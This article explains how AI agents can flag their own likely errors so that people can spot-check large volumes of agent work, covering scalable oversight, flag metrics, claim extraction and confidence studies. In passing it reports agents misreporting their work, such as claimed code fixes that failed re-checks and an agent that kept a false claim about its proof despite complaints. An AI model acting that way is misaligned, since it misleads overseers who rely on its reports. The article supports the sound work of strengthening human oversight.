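# How AI agents can flag their own weak points for human spot-checks

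## The review problem and the terms used to describe it

Self-flagging is a way to check an AI agent's work when there is too much for people to read. The agent marks the parts it rates most likely to be wrong, people check those parts, and most of the rest goes unread. Each mark is called a flag and ideally comes with a reason. A human check of selected parts is called a spot-check. Financial auditors have long spot-checked invoices, but they choose the invoices themselves, whereas a self-flagging agent influences which parts of its own work get checked.

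An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, search files and take many steps towards a goal set by a person. Agents at the AI company Anthropic now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. An agent may produce a research report, a mathematical proof or a few hundred changes to a program. To review this work, people first have to divide it into items, the smallest parts they can check separately, such as a claim, a proof step or a code change.

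### Why output outgrows review

An agent can produce an extra item with very little effort, but a person still takes roughly as long to read it as before. The best evidence of the effect on reviewers comes from software, where every change leaves a record. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally read before the changes join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

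The company coped mostly by cutting back on human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though He and colleagues point out that many defects never lead to a reversal. These figures come from a single firm with no cap on its AI budget.

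At other firms, reviewers seem to have fallen behind. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton on 655 companies. After these companies adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Comments per change also rose, by 38.6%, so reviewers seem to have kept reading properly. Hiring is a slow remedy, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code.

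A good deal of the extra output never reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and estimated that AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, a gap they put down to human bottlenecks. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. (A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey.)

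The AI companies themselves are the extreme case. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, which the paper calculates as 0.0001% of agent activity or less. These are not self-flags, because they come from separate monitoring systems and concern bad behaviour, but they show how small the share of work reviewed by people can get. Since review capacity does not grow with the number of agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) examines which cases people should review.

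### What the agent contributes

Self-flagging uses the agent's own information to help answer that question. An agent may have a record of where it guessed, which test it skipped and which two sources disagreed, and a reviewer who sees only the finished report has none of this. The agent can also make the check easier. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents hand over material suited to the task, such as a short file summarising the key steps of a data-processing program, including how it treats missing values. According to the paper, it is still an open question when an agent should check something itself and when it should pass it to a person.

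To direct a reviewer's attention, an agent has to rank its doubts as well as list them. In the experiments behind *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two papers and reviewed their own drafts. The self-reviews identified the flaws that human experts found most damning, such as the use of hand-picked and synthetic examples, but they also presented many minor complaints as about equally important. A reviewer with time to check only three points could not have told from the self-reviews which three to choose.

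### Three aims of review

Suppose an agent delivers a report with 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers have time to check 100 claims, which is their review budget. Assume that a check always settles whether a claim is right, although real reviewers get tired and miss things. In practice, nobody would know how many claims are wrong, but the arithmetic requires a number.

If the reviewers want to find and correct individual errors, they need a lopsided selection, with their 100 checks concentrated where errors are most common.

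They might instead want to know the overall error rate, perhaps to compare two agents or to decide how far to rely on next month's reports. If reviewers check only suspicious claims and find that 37.5% are wrong, they have learned almost nothing about the other claims, and applying that figure to the whole report would suggest 375 errors where there are 50. To estimate the overall rate, they need to draw claims at random, or at least with known probabilities.

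A reviewer may also have to decide whether to accept the work at all. Pistillo and colleagues treat this go/no-go authority as a separate function from review, and the separation makes sense here as well. Twenty wrong dates in a background chapter may be tolerable, but not a single error that the main recommendation rests on. Work can also be unacceptable when each of its parts is correct. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes errors in single research outputs from errors in combining them. It gives the example of ten papers that support the same conclusion and depend on the same unrecognised assumption. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Spot-checks of single claims would not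 find this error, because it lies in how the claims are combined.

### Measuring the flags

The base rate is the share of all items that are wrong, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. At that rate, reviewers with no guidance who check 100 items at random will find 5 errors on average, and nearly always between 1 and 9.

Now let the agent flag 80 claims, 30 of which really are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
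|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all errors that the agent flagged, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 30 of 80, or 37.5%. More than half of these flags are false alarms, but a flagged claim is still seven and a half times as likely to be wrong as a claim picked at random. Raising one measure usually lowers the other. An agent that flagged all 1,000 claims would have perfect recall but a precision of only 5%, and its flags would not help a reviewer choose which claims to check.

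Reviewers who check all 80 flagged claims find 30 errors and have 20 checks left for the unflagged remainder, the 920 claims that the agent did not mark. These contain 20 errors, a rate of about 2.2%, so 20 random checks find 0.4 of an error on average. In total the reviewers catch about 30 errors, six times the 5 they would catch with the same effort and no flags. But about 20 errors remain in the report, and there is a 64% chance that the 20 random checks find none of them.

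Many agents can give a probability for each claim instead of a plain mark, and two further measures apply to such scores. One is discrimination, which is how well a score ranks wrong claims above right ones. The usual statistic for it is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the score rates a randomly chosen wrong claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Treated as a score with two levels, the 80 flags have an AUROC of 0.77.

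Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the claims to which it assigns an 80% probability.

An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it gives every claim in the report a 95% chance of being right, its calibration is perfect, because 950 of the 1,000 claims are right. But its AUROC is 0.5, and the scores don't show reviewers which claims to check first. If it instead gives the 80 flagged claims a 90% chance and the other 920 a 99% chance, the ranking is as good as with the original flags and leads reviewers to the same 30 errors. But the probabilities are badly off, because only 62.5% of the flagged claims are right, and 97.8% of the others. The stated chances of error add up to about 17 expected errors, a third of the true number.

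Finding errors depends on discrimination. A reviewer who can check only a fixed number of items can ignore the stated probabilities and start with the items ranked most likely to be wrong. Calibration matters when someone uses those probabilities to estimate the error rate or to decide which work to accept unread.

### Errors the agent cannot detect

Reviewers learn the precision of the flags by checking them. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on how many errors are in the unflagged claims. The 60% figure requires knowing that there are 20 such errors, which reviewers who check only the flagged claims never find out. They would confirm the same 30 errors among the 80 flags whether the unflagged claims contained 20 more errors or 200.

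The central difficulty is that the agent that made the errors also decides where people look, so it will not flag errors it cannot detect. For example, an agent might misread thousands as millions in one table and draw 15 claims from it. When asked to look for weak points, it may well misread the table again and pass all 15 claims as sound. The agent can flag a claim without knowing it is wrong if a guess, a failed search or a conflict between sources gives it some doubt, but it has no such doubt about mistakes it makes confidently.

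Tests of AI systems as reviewers suggest that the blind spots can be large and depend heavily on the kind of work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three widely used AI reviewers on instruction files, the text files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. The reviewers found between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,962 concerns that people had validated. At the higher rate, a reviewer would find about 2 of the 50 errors in the example. The same agents review ordinary source code competently, and the study attributes the difference to the lack of any test that shows whether an instruction file is correct.

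*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found a more even division of strengths between AI and human reviewers. It tested four versions of an AI reviewer on 72 statistical projects that people had also reviewed. The AI reviewers caught technical errors that the human reviewers often overlooked, but fell short on interpreting the statistics and on criticism that needed knowledge of the field. Specialist guidance changed what the AI reviewers focused on, but made no statistically detectable difference to the share of human-confirmed weaknesses they found.

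Neither study had agents flag their own work, so their figures do not directly apply to self-flagging. An agent may do better on its own work, because it can have information about where it cut corners, or worse, because it still has the misunderstanding that caused the error. A second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that its blind spots differ from the first agent's, yet 47% of respondents in the survey Kerner describes said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Training may make the problem worse if the errors that remain are mainly ones human reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues consider letting an agent select a few key papers for people to assess, but object that this replaces the difficulty of weighing many papers with the need to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

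### Scalable oversight

Self-flagging belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work they cannot fully check. Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the limits of human ability, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Its experiment gave people an unreliable chatbot to consult on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long texts they had limited time to read. People with the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than people without it, so an imperfect assistant could still improve human judgement.

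Researchers had already proposed more elaborate methods in 2018, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and methods that break a hard question into parts that a person can assess. Early research on models that criticise their own answers is part of the same body of work. The limits of these methods are unclear. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that they could easily enable average online crowd-workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

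Self-flagging is among the simpler methods, and it mainly addresses the shortage of time. It can direct a reviewer to the right claim out of 1,000, but the reviewer must still be able to judge that claim. Bowkis and colleagues mention a similar method, review interfaces that require agents to point to important decision points. They expect such aids to be insufficient on their own for the hardest research judgements because human judgement is limited. There is little prior work on the shortage of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and its authors knew of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

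## Preparing an agent's work for spot-checks

Before an agent flags anything, its output has to be split into a list of items for reviewers to check. Each entry should hold one item, the evidence for it, the result of any automatic check and the other items it relies on. A language model usually does the splitting, because a person would have to read all the output to do it. The model should preferably not be the agent that did the work, because reviewers won't check a claim it leaves off the list. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system in which a separate model extracts the claims before any check runs, so the results cannot influence which claims get checked.

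### Splitting text into claims

Prose lacks the natural boundaries of code changes and proof steps. One sentence may hold several claims, and separating them can change their meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing tool breaks this into fragments, including the bare claim that France has 64.5 million people. A reviewer who sees only that fragment may compare it with a figure that includes the overseas departments and mark a correct claim as wrong. Another tool keeps the sentence whole, so one wrong year makes the entire item wrong. TriQua stores the core claim with a list of qualifiers, here the date and the exclusion, and marks each part separately.

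The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) give a workable order. The model picks out a verifiable sentence, rewrites it to make sense alone, works out how its parts relate, and then splits it. If it cannot restore the context, it reports that and produces no claim. Reviewers should keep such sentences on the list and read them in their original context. One pass may not be enough. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) added a second because their model, now an old one, often left several claims in one sentence.

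Splitting errors are common enough to matter. Liu and colleagues had two AI judges assess the claims that three tools extracted from 200 long answers. Depending on the tool and the judge, 2% to 9% of the claims did not make sense on their own, and about 1% to 9% did not follow from the original text. In a report with 1,000 claims, 20 to 90 claims might lack context, which is comparable to the 50 real errors in the earlier example. One tool extracted 5,198 claims and another extracted 10,686 from the same answers, so error rates per claim are comparable only if the same tool did the splitting.

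Short sentences may not need splitting. In the same study, models that judged short claims whole did better overall than models that first split them with any of the three tools.

### Omissions

A reviewer who picks claims to check from a list can't pick an omission, because it isn't on the list. The best evidence of how much this matters is *OmitEHR* (2026), in which two clinicians reviewed AI-written summaries of 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary.

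Automatic reviewers are bad at finding missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and used eight AI judge designs to score both notes. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When it was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

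Rewording the instructions did not help much. It helped more to have a model first list the facts established in the consultation, then look for each one in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version that did both in one step caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most omissions, and *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, concludes that finding them remains mainly a human job.

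For other kinds of work, the list of expected contents can come from the assignment. In Sun and colleagues' system, a model writes the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's answer, so the agent cannot narrow the task unnoticed, for example to passing the tests it was given. Each requirement can then go on the reviewers' list, whether or not the agent addressed it.

### Attaching evidence to each item

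A person can check an item much faster if the agent attaches the source passage, command log or test result. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports an eight-person study in which participants who had to check AI answers about documents without source passages often resorted to keyword search. A good test of attached evidence, proposed in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), is whether a person can verify the claim faster than they could redo the work.

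The evidence should come from records that software made while the agent worked. An agent's own account is a poor substitute. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), four of ten reported code fixes failed a mechanical re-check. Sun and colleagues tie each claim about an action to the recorded command and its result. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to data analysis. An agent can ground a claim such as "revenue grew 12.3%" only in a value that its code computed, and the system records which data went into that value.

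Such a link shows where a number came from, but the sentence that uses it can still be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files accepts almost all of these numbers. Evidence for a number therefore has to identify the experiment, metric and run as well as the value.

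Agents can misread a source when they take notes on it. For *ProReviewer* (2026), two people audited 120 comments that an AI reviewer had made on scientific papers, along with the notes it cited. The notes supported 98.3% of the comments, but only 87.2% of the notes were faithful to the paper. Some of the errors came from reading the wrong row or column of a table, so the person doing the spot-check needs a link to the table itself.

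### Letting machines check first

Tests and scripts take so little effort per item that they can be run on the whole list before a person looks at any of it. *C-RE-ACT* (2026) used a script, with no language model, to test every checkable claim in 280 AI-written reports on mobile-network incidents. Claims about metrics were almost always sound, but the list of affected components matched the data in only 209 reports. Of the 62 reports that missed a component, 56 did so because one tool had returned a wrong answer to a badly phrased question. A person reading a handful of reports could easily have missed that pattern.

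Where no reliable check exists, the system Sun and colleagues describe records the claim as not verified and never counts doubt as a pass. They tested it on 36 computing tasks for which some recorded attempts had worked and others had failed. Ranking the attempts by their check results put a working one in first place on 30 tasks, against 24 when the same AI model scored transcripts of the attempts. (Ties for first place counted as successes.)

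A passed check can easily give too much reassurance. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that a passed check certifies the artefact that was checked, which may not match the author's claim. The paper recommends recording whether each claim rests on a formal proof, a computation or no check at all.

The division of labour is clearest in mathematics. Proof-checking programs such as Lean and Isabelle verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, but they cannot check whether the theorem means what its author intended. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives an example: if a model tries to formalise 3/2 = 1.5 without specifying the type of number, Lean uses whole-number division and will accept a proof that 3/2 = 1. Mismatches like this were the most common problem in *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalise economics research.

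People therefore need to read the theorem statement and the definitions it uses, but can leave checking the proof to the machine. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a tool that finds these definitions by following everything that can affect the theorem's meaning and ignoring whatever appears only in proofs. For Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, it cut the number of entries to read from 1,963 to 5. In a cryptography project that consisted largely of definitions, it cut the number by an average of only 27%. These figures assume that Lean's standard libraries can be trusted, and some entries may take much longer to read than others.

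### The Isabelle case

An April 2026 experiment gives an idea of how much work is left to humans. When Isabelle prints a formula, it sometimes drops labels that are needed to read the formula back in correctly. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) wanted to prove that an algorithm keeps enough labels and no redundant ones. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 some earlier informal papers, the program code and one worked example. The agent drafted the definitions, theorem statements and proofs as an ordinary mathematical paper.

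The first draft took largely the right approach, but a human reviewer found that key definitions were missing, that the proofs needlessly covered only a restricted class of formulas, and that a loophole made one theorem trivially true. In three further rounds, the agent also reviewed its own draft and then simulated a peer review. These checks caught some real faults, including a misused assumption. But the simulated reviewers approved the paper fairly quickly, and the human expert still had to find many slightly wrong definitions, wrong assumptions and a few logical errors.

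The finished draft cost $70 and took two hours of computing and one day of human review. A human expert's version took about five days and was clearer.

A second agent then translated the draft into Isabelle for about $140. Isabelle checked the proofs, so the human reviewers mainly checked whether the formal statements and definitions matched the paper. They found that the agent had proved the main theorems only for an abstract version of the algorithm, and the agent then corrected this. The agent also claimed that its proof held for any order of processing the labels, although it had fixed one order, and it never corrected this despite repeated complaints. The day of review does not include this later work. The reviewers were also specialists, so a less expert team should expect to spend longer.

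### Recording which items depend on which

Suppose two figures in a report each have a 5% chance of being wrong. Twelve later claims depend on the first figure, an estimate of market size, and none depend on the second. If the market estimate is wrong and all twelve claims fail as a result, the report contains 13 wrong claims. Checking the estimate therefore prevents 0.05 × 13 = 0.65 wrong claims on average, compared with 0.05 for checking the second figure. The second figure would need a 65% chance of being wrong for checking it to be equally useful.

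In practice some of the later claims would still hold if the estimate were wrong, perhaps because they depend only on the rough size of the market. If half of them held, a wrong estimate would lead to seven wrong claims, and checking it would still be worth seven times as much. Every item on the list can be ranked the same way, by how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do.

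*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors spread when agents answered 58 business-analysis questions, many of which shared intermediate results. Wrong answers that other answers reused accounted for 13.3% of the lost marks, and the answers that inherited those errors accounted for another 28.5%. Each reused wrong answer made about two others wrong. In one run, an agent sorted advertising images into the wrong groups, which caused four later answers about audiences, budgets and creative strategy to fail. On the same advertising task, one agent setup lost 30% of the available marks, all to isolated errors. Another setup using the same model lost only 23% to isolated errors but 41% overall, because other errors spread.

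A record of dependencies is also useful after a check. Sun and colleagues lower each intermediate claim's status to match the weakest claim it relies on, so if a figure used by 12 claims fails a check, all 12 are immediately in doubt. They exempt the final result and test it directly against the task's requirements, because a conclusion can still be right when a step in the argument for it is faulty.

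### Using error rates by stage

Reviewers can also learn which stages of an agent system go wrong most often, and use this before the agent has flagged anything. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues measured this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) for three open-source deep-research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In these systems, a searcher copies or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In one system, a separate reporter drafts the chapters.

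An AI judge compared up to 200 sampled outputs from each stage with the material that stage had received. It counted a sentence as a mistake if the material did not support it, if the sentence relied on uncited material, or if its citations were missing or incomplete. The judge chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 test sentences.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
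| Mistakes in copied extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Mistakes in searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Mistakes in researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistakes in reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Mistakes by orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Share of final-report errors that began with orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

AI-Q's searcher summarises all the pages from a search together, while the other two searchers summarise one page at a time and make far fewer mistakes. Someone checking intermediate material should therefore spend most of their time on text that combines several sources and little on single-page extracts.

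The final report needs a different approach. Most errors in AI-Q's report begin with its orchestrator, even though the orchestrator makes mistakes less than half as often as the researcher. This is partly because some of the researcher's output never reaches the report. The method of tracing errors also raises the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first faulty stage. If both stages got a sentence wrong, the error counts against the orchestrator.

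About 41 of every 100 sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports lacked adequate support from one. At the rates in the table, roughly 35 of those 41 went wrong at the orchestrator, and a reviewer could find them by comparing the report with the orchestrator's inputs, without going back to the web. Most were citation faults, so the claims may well be true. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every stage, 95% of the final errors were unsupported claims, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. A reviewer of TrajectoryKit's reports should start with the precise numbers and open the sources.

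The rates can also guide repairs. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator copied extracts instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, though that gain is uncertain because the standard errors were about 4 points. The share of citations that supported their claims rose more clearly, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

A team can't safely apply any of these rates to another system. The three systems have similar designs, but their orchestrators' mistake rates range from 16.8% to 92.5%. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the choice of model explains much of the difference in the kinds of errors. A team would have to measure its own system, and measure it again after changing the model.

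## Asking an agent where it may be wrong

Once the work is divided into items, reviewers can ask the agent which ones may be wrong. The simplest way is to ask for a probability for each item. Reviewers can also tell the agent to look for bugs, ask for an estimate before the work starts, compare several attempts at the same task, read the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated, or give the work to a fresh copy of the model. None of these methods requires further training.

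### Stated probabilities

The agent gets the numbered list and states how likely each item is to be right. This adds a few words per item and works with any model that can write a number. Asking after the work is finished is safer. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average success fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, as agents had to report more about their uncertainty while they worked.

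Confidence scores usually fail by bunching near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers and was right about 82% of the time. On the medical questions in *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol gave 180 of its 237 wrong answers a probability of at least 90%. A reviewer who read only the answers below 90% would have missed three quarters of the errors.

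Spreading out the confidence scores does not solve this by itself. A second model in the same study, Jev, gave a confidence of 90% or more to only 48 of its 346 wrong answers. But users could not accept any more of its answers at a given accuracy, and on one question set its AUROC was 0.645, compared with 0.768 for GPT-6 Sol.

Agents can overrate or underrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs and guessed their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also consistently too high, but Claude Opus 5 was usually more than 10 points too low. On one hard program, though, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

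Recent models are better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answered questions about changes in land use from four decades of satellite images. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra, about as good as the flags in the 1,000-claim example. But the models used the confidence scale very differently. Opus 5.5 stated 90% or more in only 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of them, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. Reviewers therefore can't rank items from different models together by stated confidence.

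A misleading cue can make an agent's ranking of its own weak points useless. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers to the ages of their writers. The youngest writer had used the most formal language, and five models were at least as confident when wrong as when right. This case study used only three texts, but the same problem could arise in reports, which also contain claims that look authoritative and are wrong.

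*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their scores, while more information about the task reduced the error. It therefore makes sense to tell an agent what counts as wrong when asking it to flag its weak points.

### Asking before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same 100 tasks, drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the chance that each patch (the code changes for one task) would succeed. This agent could read the code but not run it.

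The table gives the results, with 95% intervals for AUROC where the paper states them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
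| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

After doing the work, every model predicted a success rate at least twice its actual one. The estimates also ranked the patches poorly, as measured by AUROC. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals are wide and most of the AUROCs could be no better than chance.

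Estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, for all three models. No single difference is statistically significant, but it is odd that the agents did no worse without a patch to look at. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the agent. On one task, the agent initially gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

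An early estimate takes only one read through the material, and reviewers can add the risks it names to their list. But it can't identify specific faulty lines, because the work hasn't been written yet, and it fails completely when a model is sure of everything, as Gemini was at 99%. A newer model did somewhat better on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. Its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714 on the 87 conjectures it then attempted.

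Estimates made during the work were less useful. Kaddour and colleagues asked for them a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. Its confidence dropped on 97% of tasks, and GPT's dropped on 71%. Confidence fell almost equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and the two averages stayed within 5 points of each other, so the drop does not show that the agents were noticing their own mistakes. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

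*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on web research. Five open-weight models researched hard questions online and stated their confidence at every step. The AUROC of these estimates was at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. The agents kept switching from one line of search to another, on average 8.5 times per run on one set of questions, so an early doubt often concerned a search that had no bearing on the final answer. Reviewers should use the final estimate and ignore earlier dips in confidence.

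### Telling the agent to look for bugs

An agent asked whether a patch is correct tends to look for signs that it is. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also tried telling the reviewing agent to look for problems first and only then estimate the probability that the patch was correct. This took about twice as many steps as the ordinary review and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. The share of failed patches that the agent rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%.

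One example comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to make search results include a book's identifier from Project Runeberg, a digital archive. The patch added one line, which put the identifier on the list of fields the program fetches from its search index. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched the way the program handled other archives and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function, which builds the reply sent to the user, did not include the new field, so the program would fetch the identifier and then drop it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and it failed.

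The instruction does not always work this well. On another failed patch, the bug-finding reviewer mentioned minor concerns and still gave 85%.

A lower average could also mean that the instruction lowers the model's estimates for all patches, whether or not they work. To check, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted each bug-finding estimate from the ordinary estimate for the same patch, then compared the average drop on failed and successful patches. If looking for bugs provides information about whether a patch works, the drop should be larger on the failed patches.

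GPT's scores dropped by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so the search did not help it tell bad patches from good ones. Claude's dropped by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. The gaps for Claude and Gemini suggest that the search found real faults, but neither gap is statistically significant.

Other experiments also point to better detection with more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) added one sentence to an AI reviewer's rules, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. The reviewer then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10, a rise of 26.8 percentage points. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 12.5 points, though that rise could be due to chance.

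False alarms are the typical failure of this method, and vague requests make them more common. In a test on scientific code, Dong's reviewer flagged 68.7% of correct programs over eight readings, sometimes because a program written for one step did not solve the whole problem. When the request named the step, the reviewer flagged only 36.0% of correct programs, but it also flagged fewer of the faulty ones, 72.8% instead of 87.7%.

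### What recalibration can repair

If a model's scores are all too high or all too low, recalibrating them takes less work than searching for a bug. Recalibration replaces the model's stated probabilities with ones fitted to its past results on items people have already checked for correctness.

Platt scaling is a common calibration method. When applied to probabilities, it converts each one to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies by one constant, adds another and converts the result back to a probability. Temperature scaling is simpler and only divides the log-odds by a constant before converting back.

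One agent in the 1,000-claim example gave its 80 flagged claims a 90% chance of being right and the rest 99%. Multiplying the log-odds of these probabilities by 1.37 and subtracting 2.51 changes them to about 62% and 98%, close to the true shares of correct claims. The expected number of errors is then about 50, which matches the true number.

But the same 80 claims are still at the top of the list, and checking them still finds the same 30 errors. Recalibration with a positive multiplier keeps the claims in their original order, so if the agent rated a wrong claim as safer than a right one, the wrong claim stays lower on the list.

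Kaddour and colleagues measured GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success rates among patches with similar estimates. Platt scaling cut the error from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the bug-finding prompt achieved. But the original scores had an AUROC of only 0.58, so good calibration mostly means giving every patch an estimated chance of success close to 35%. Such estimates help predict how many patches will fail, but they give a reviewer almost no help in choosing which to read.

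Temperature scaling gave a similar result in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026). GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 97% on a placement task where it was right 53% of the time. Rescaling removed almost all of the overconfidence, but AUROC barely changed, going from 0.64 to 0.62.

The correction also applies only to the kind of work that supplied the data. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 16 points overconfident in *Clean Scores*, but it was almost perfectly calibrated when it judged whether portraits were AI-generated, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). A correction fitted to the first task would make the model's stated confidence less accurate on the second.

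Calibration also needs to be refitted for each new model version. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration error fell from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6, while accuracy hardly changed.

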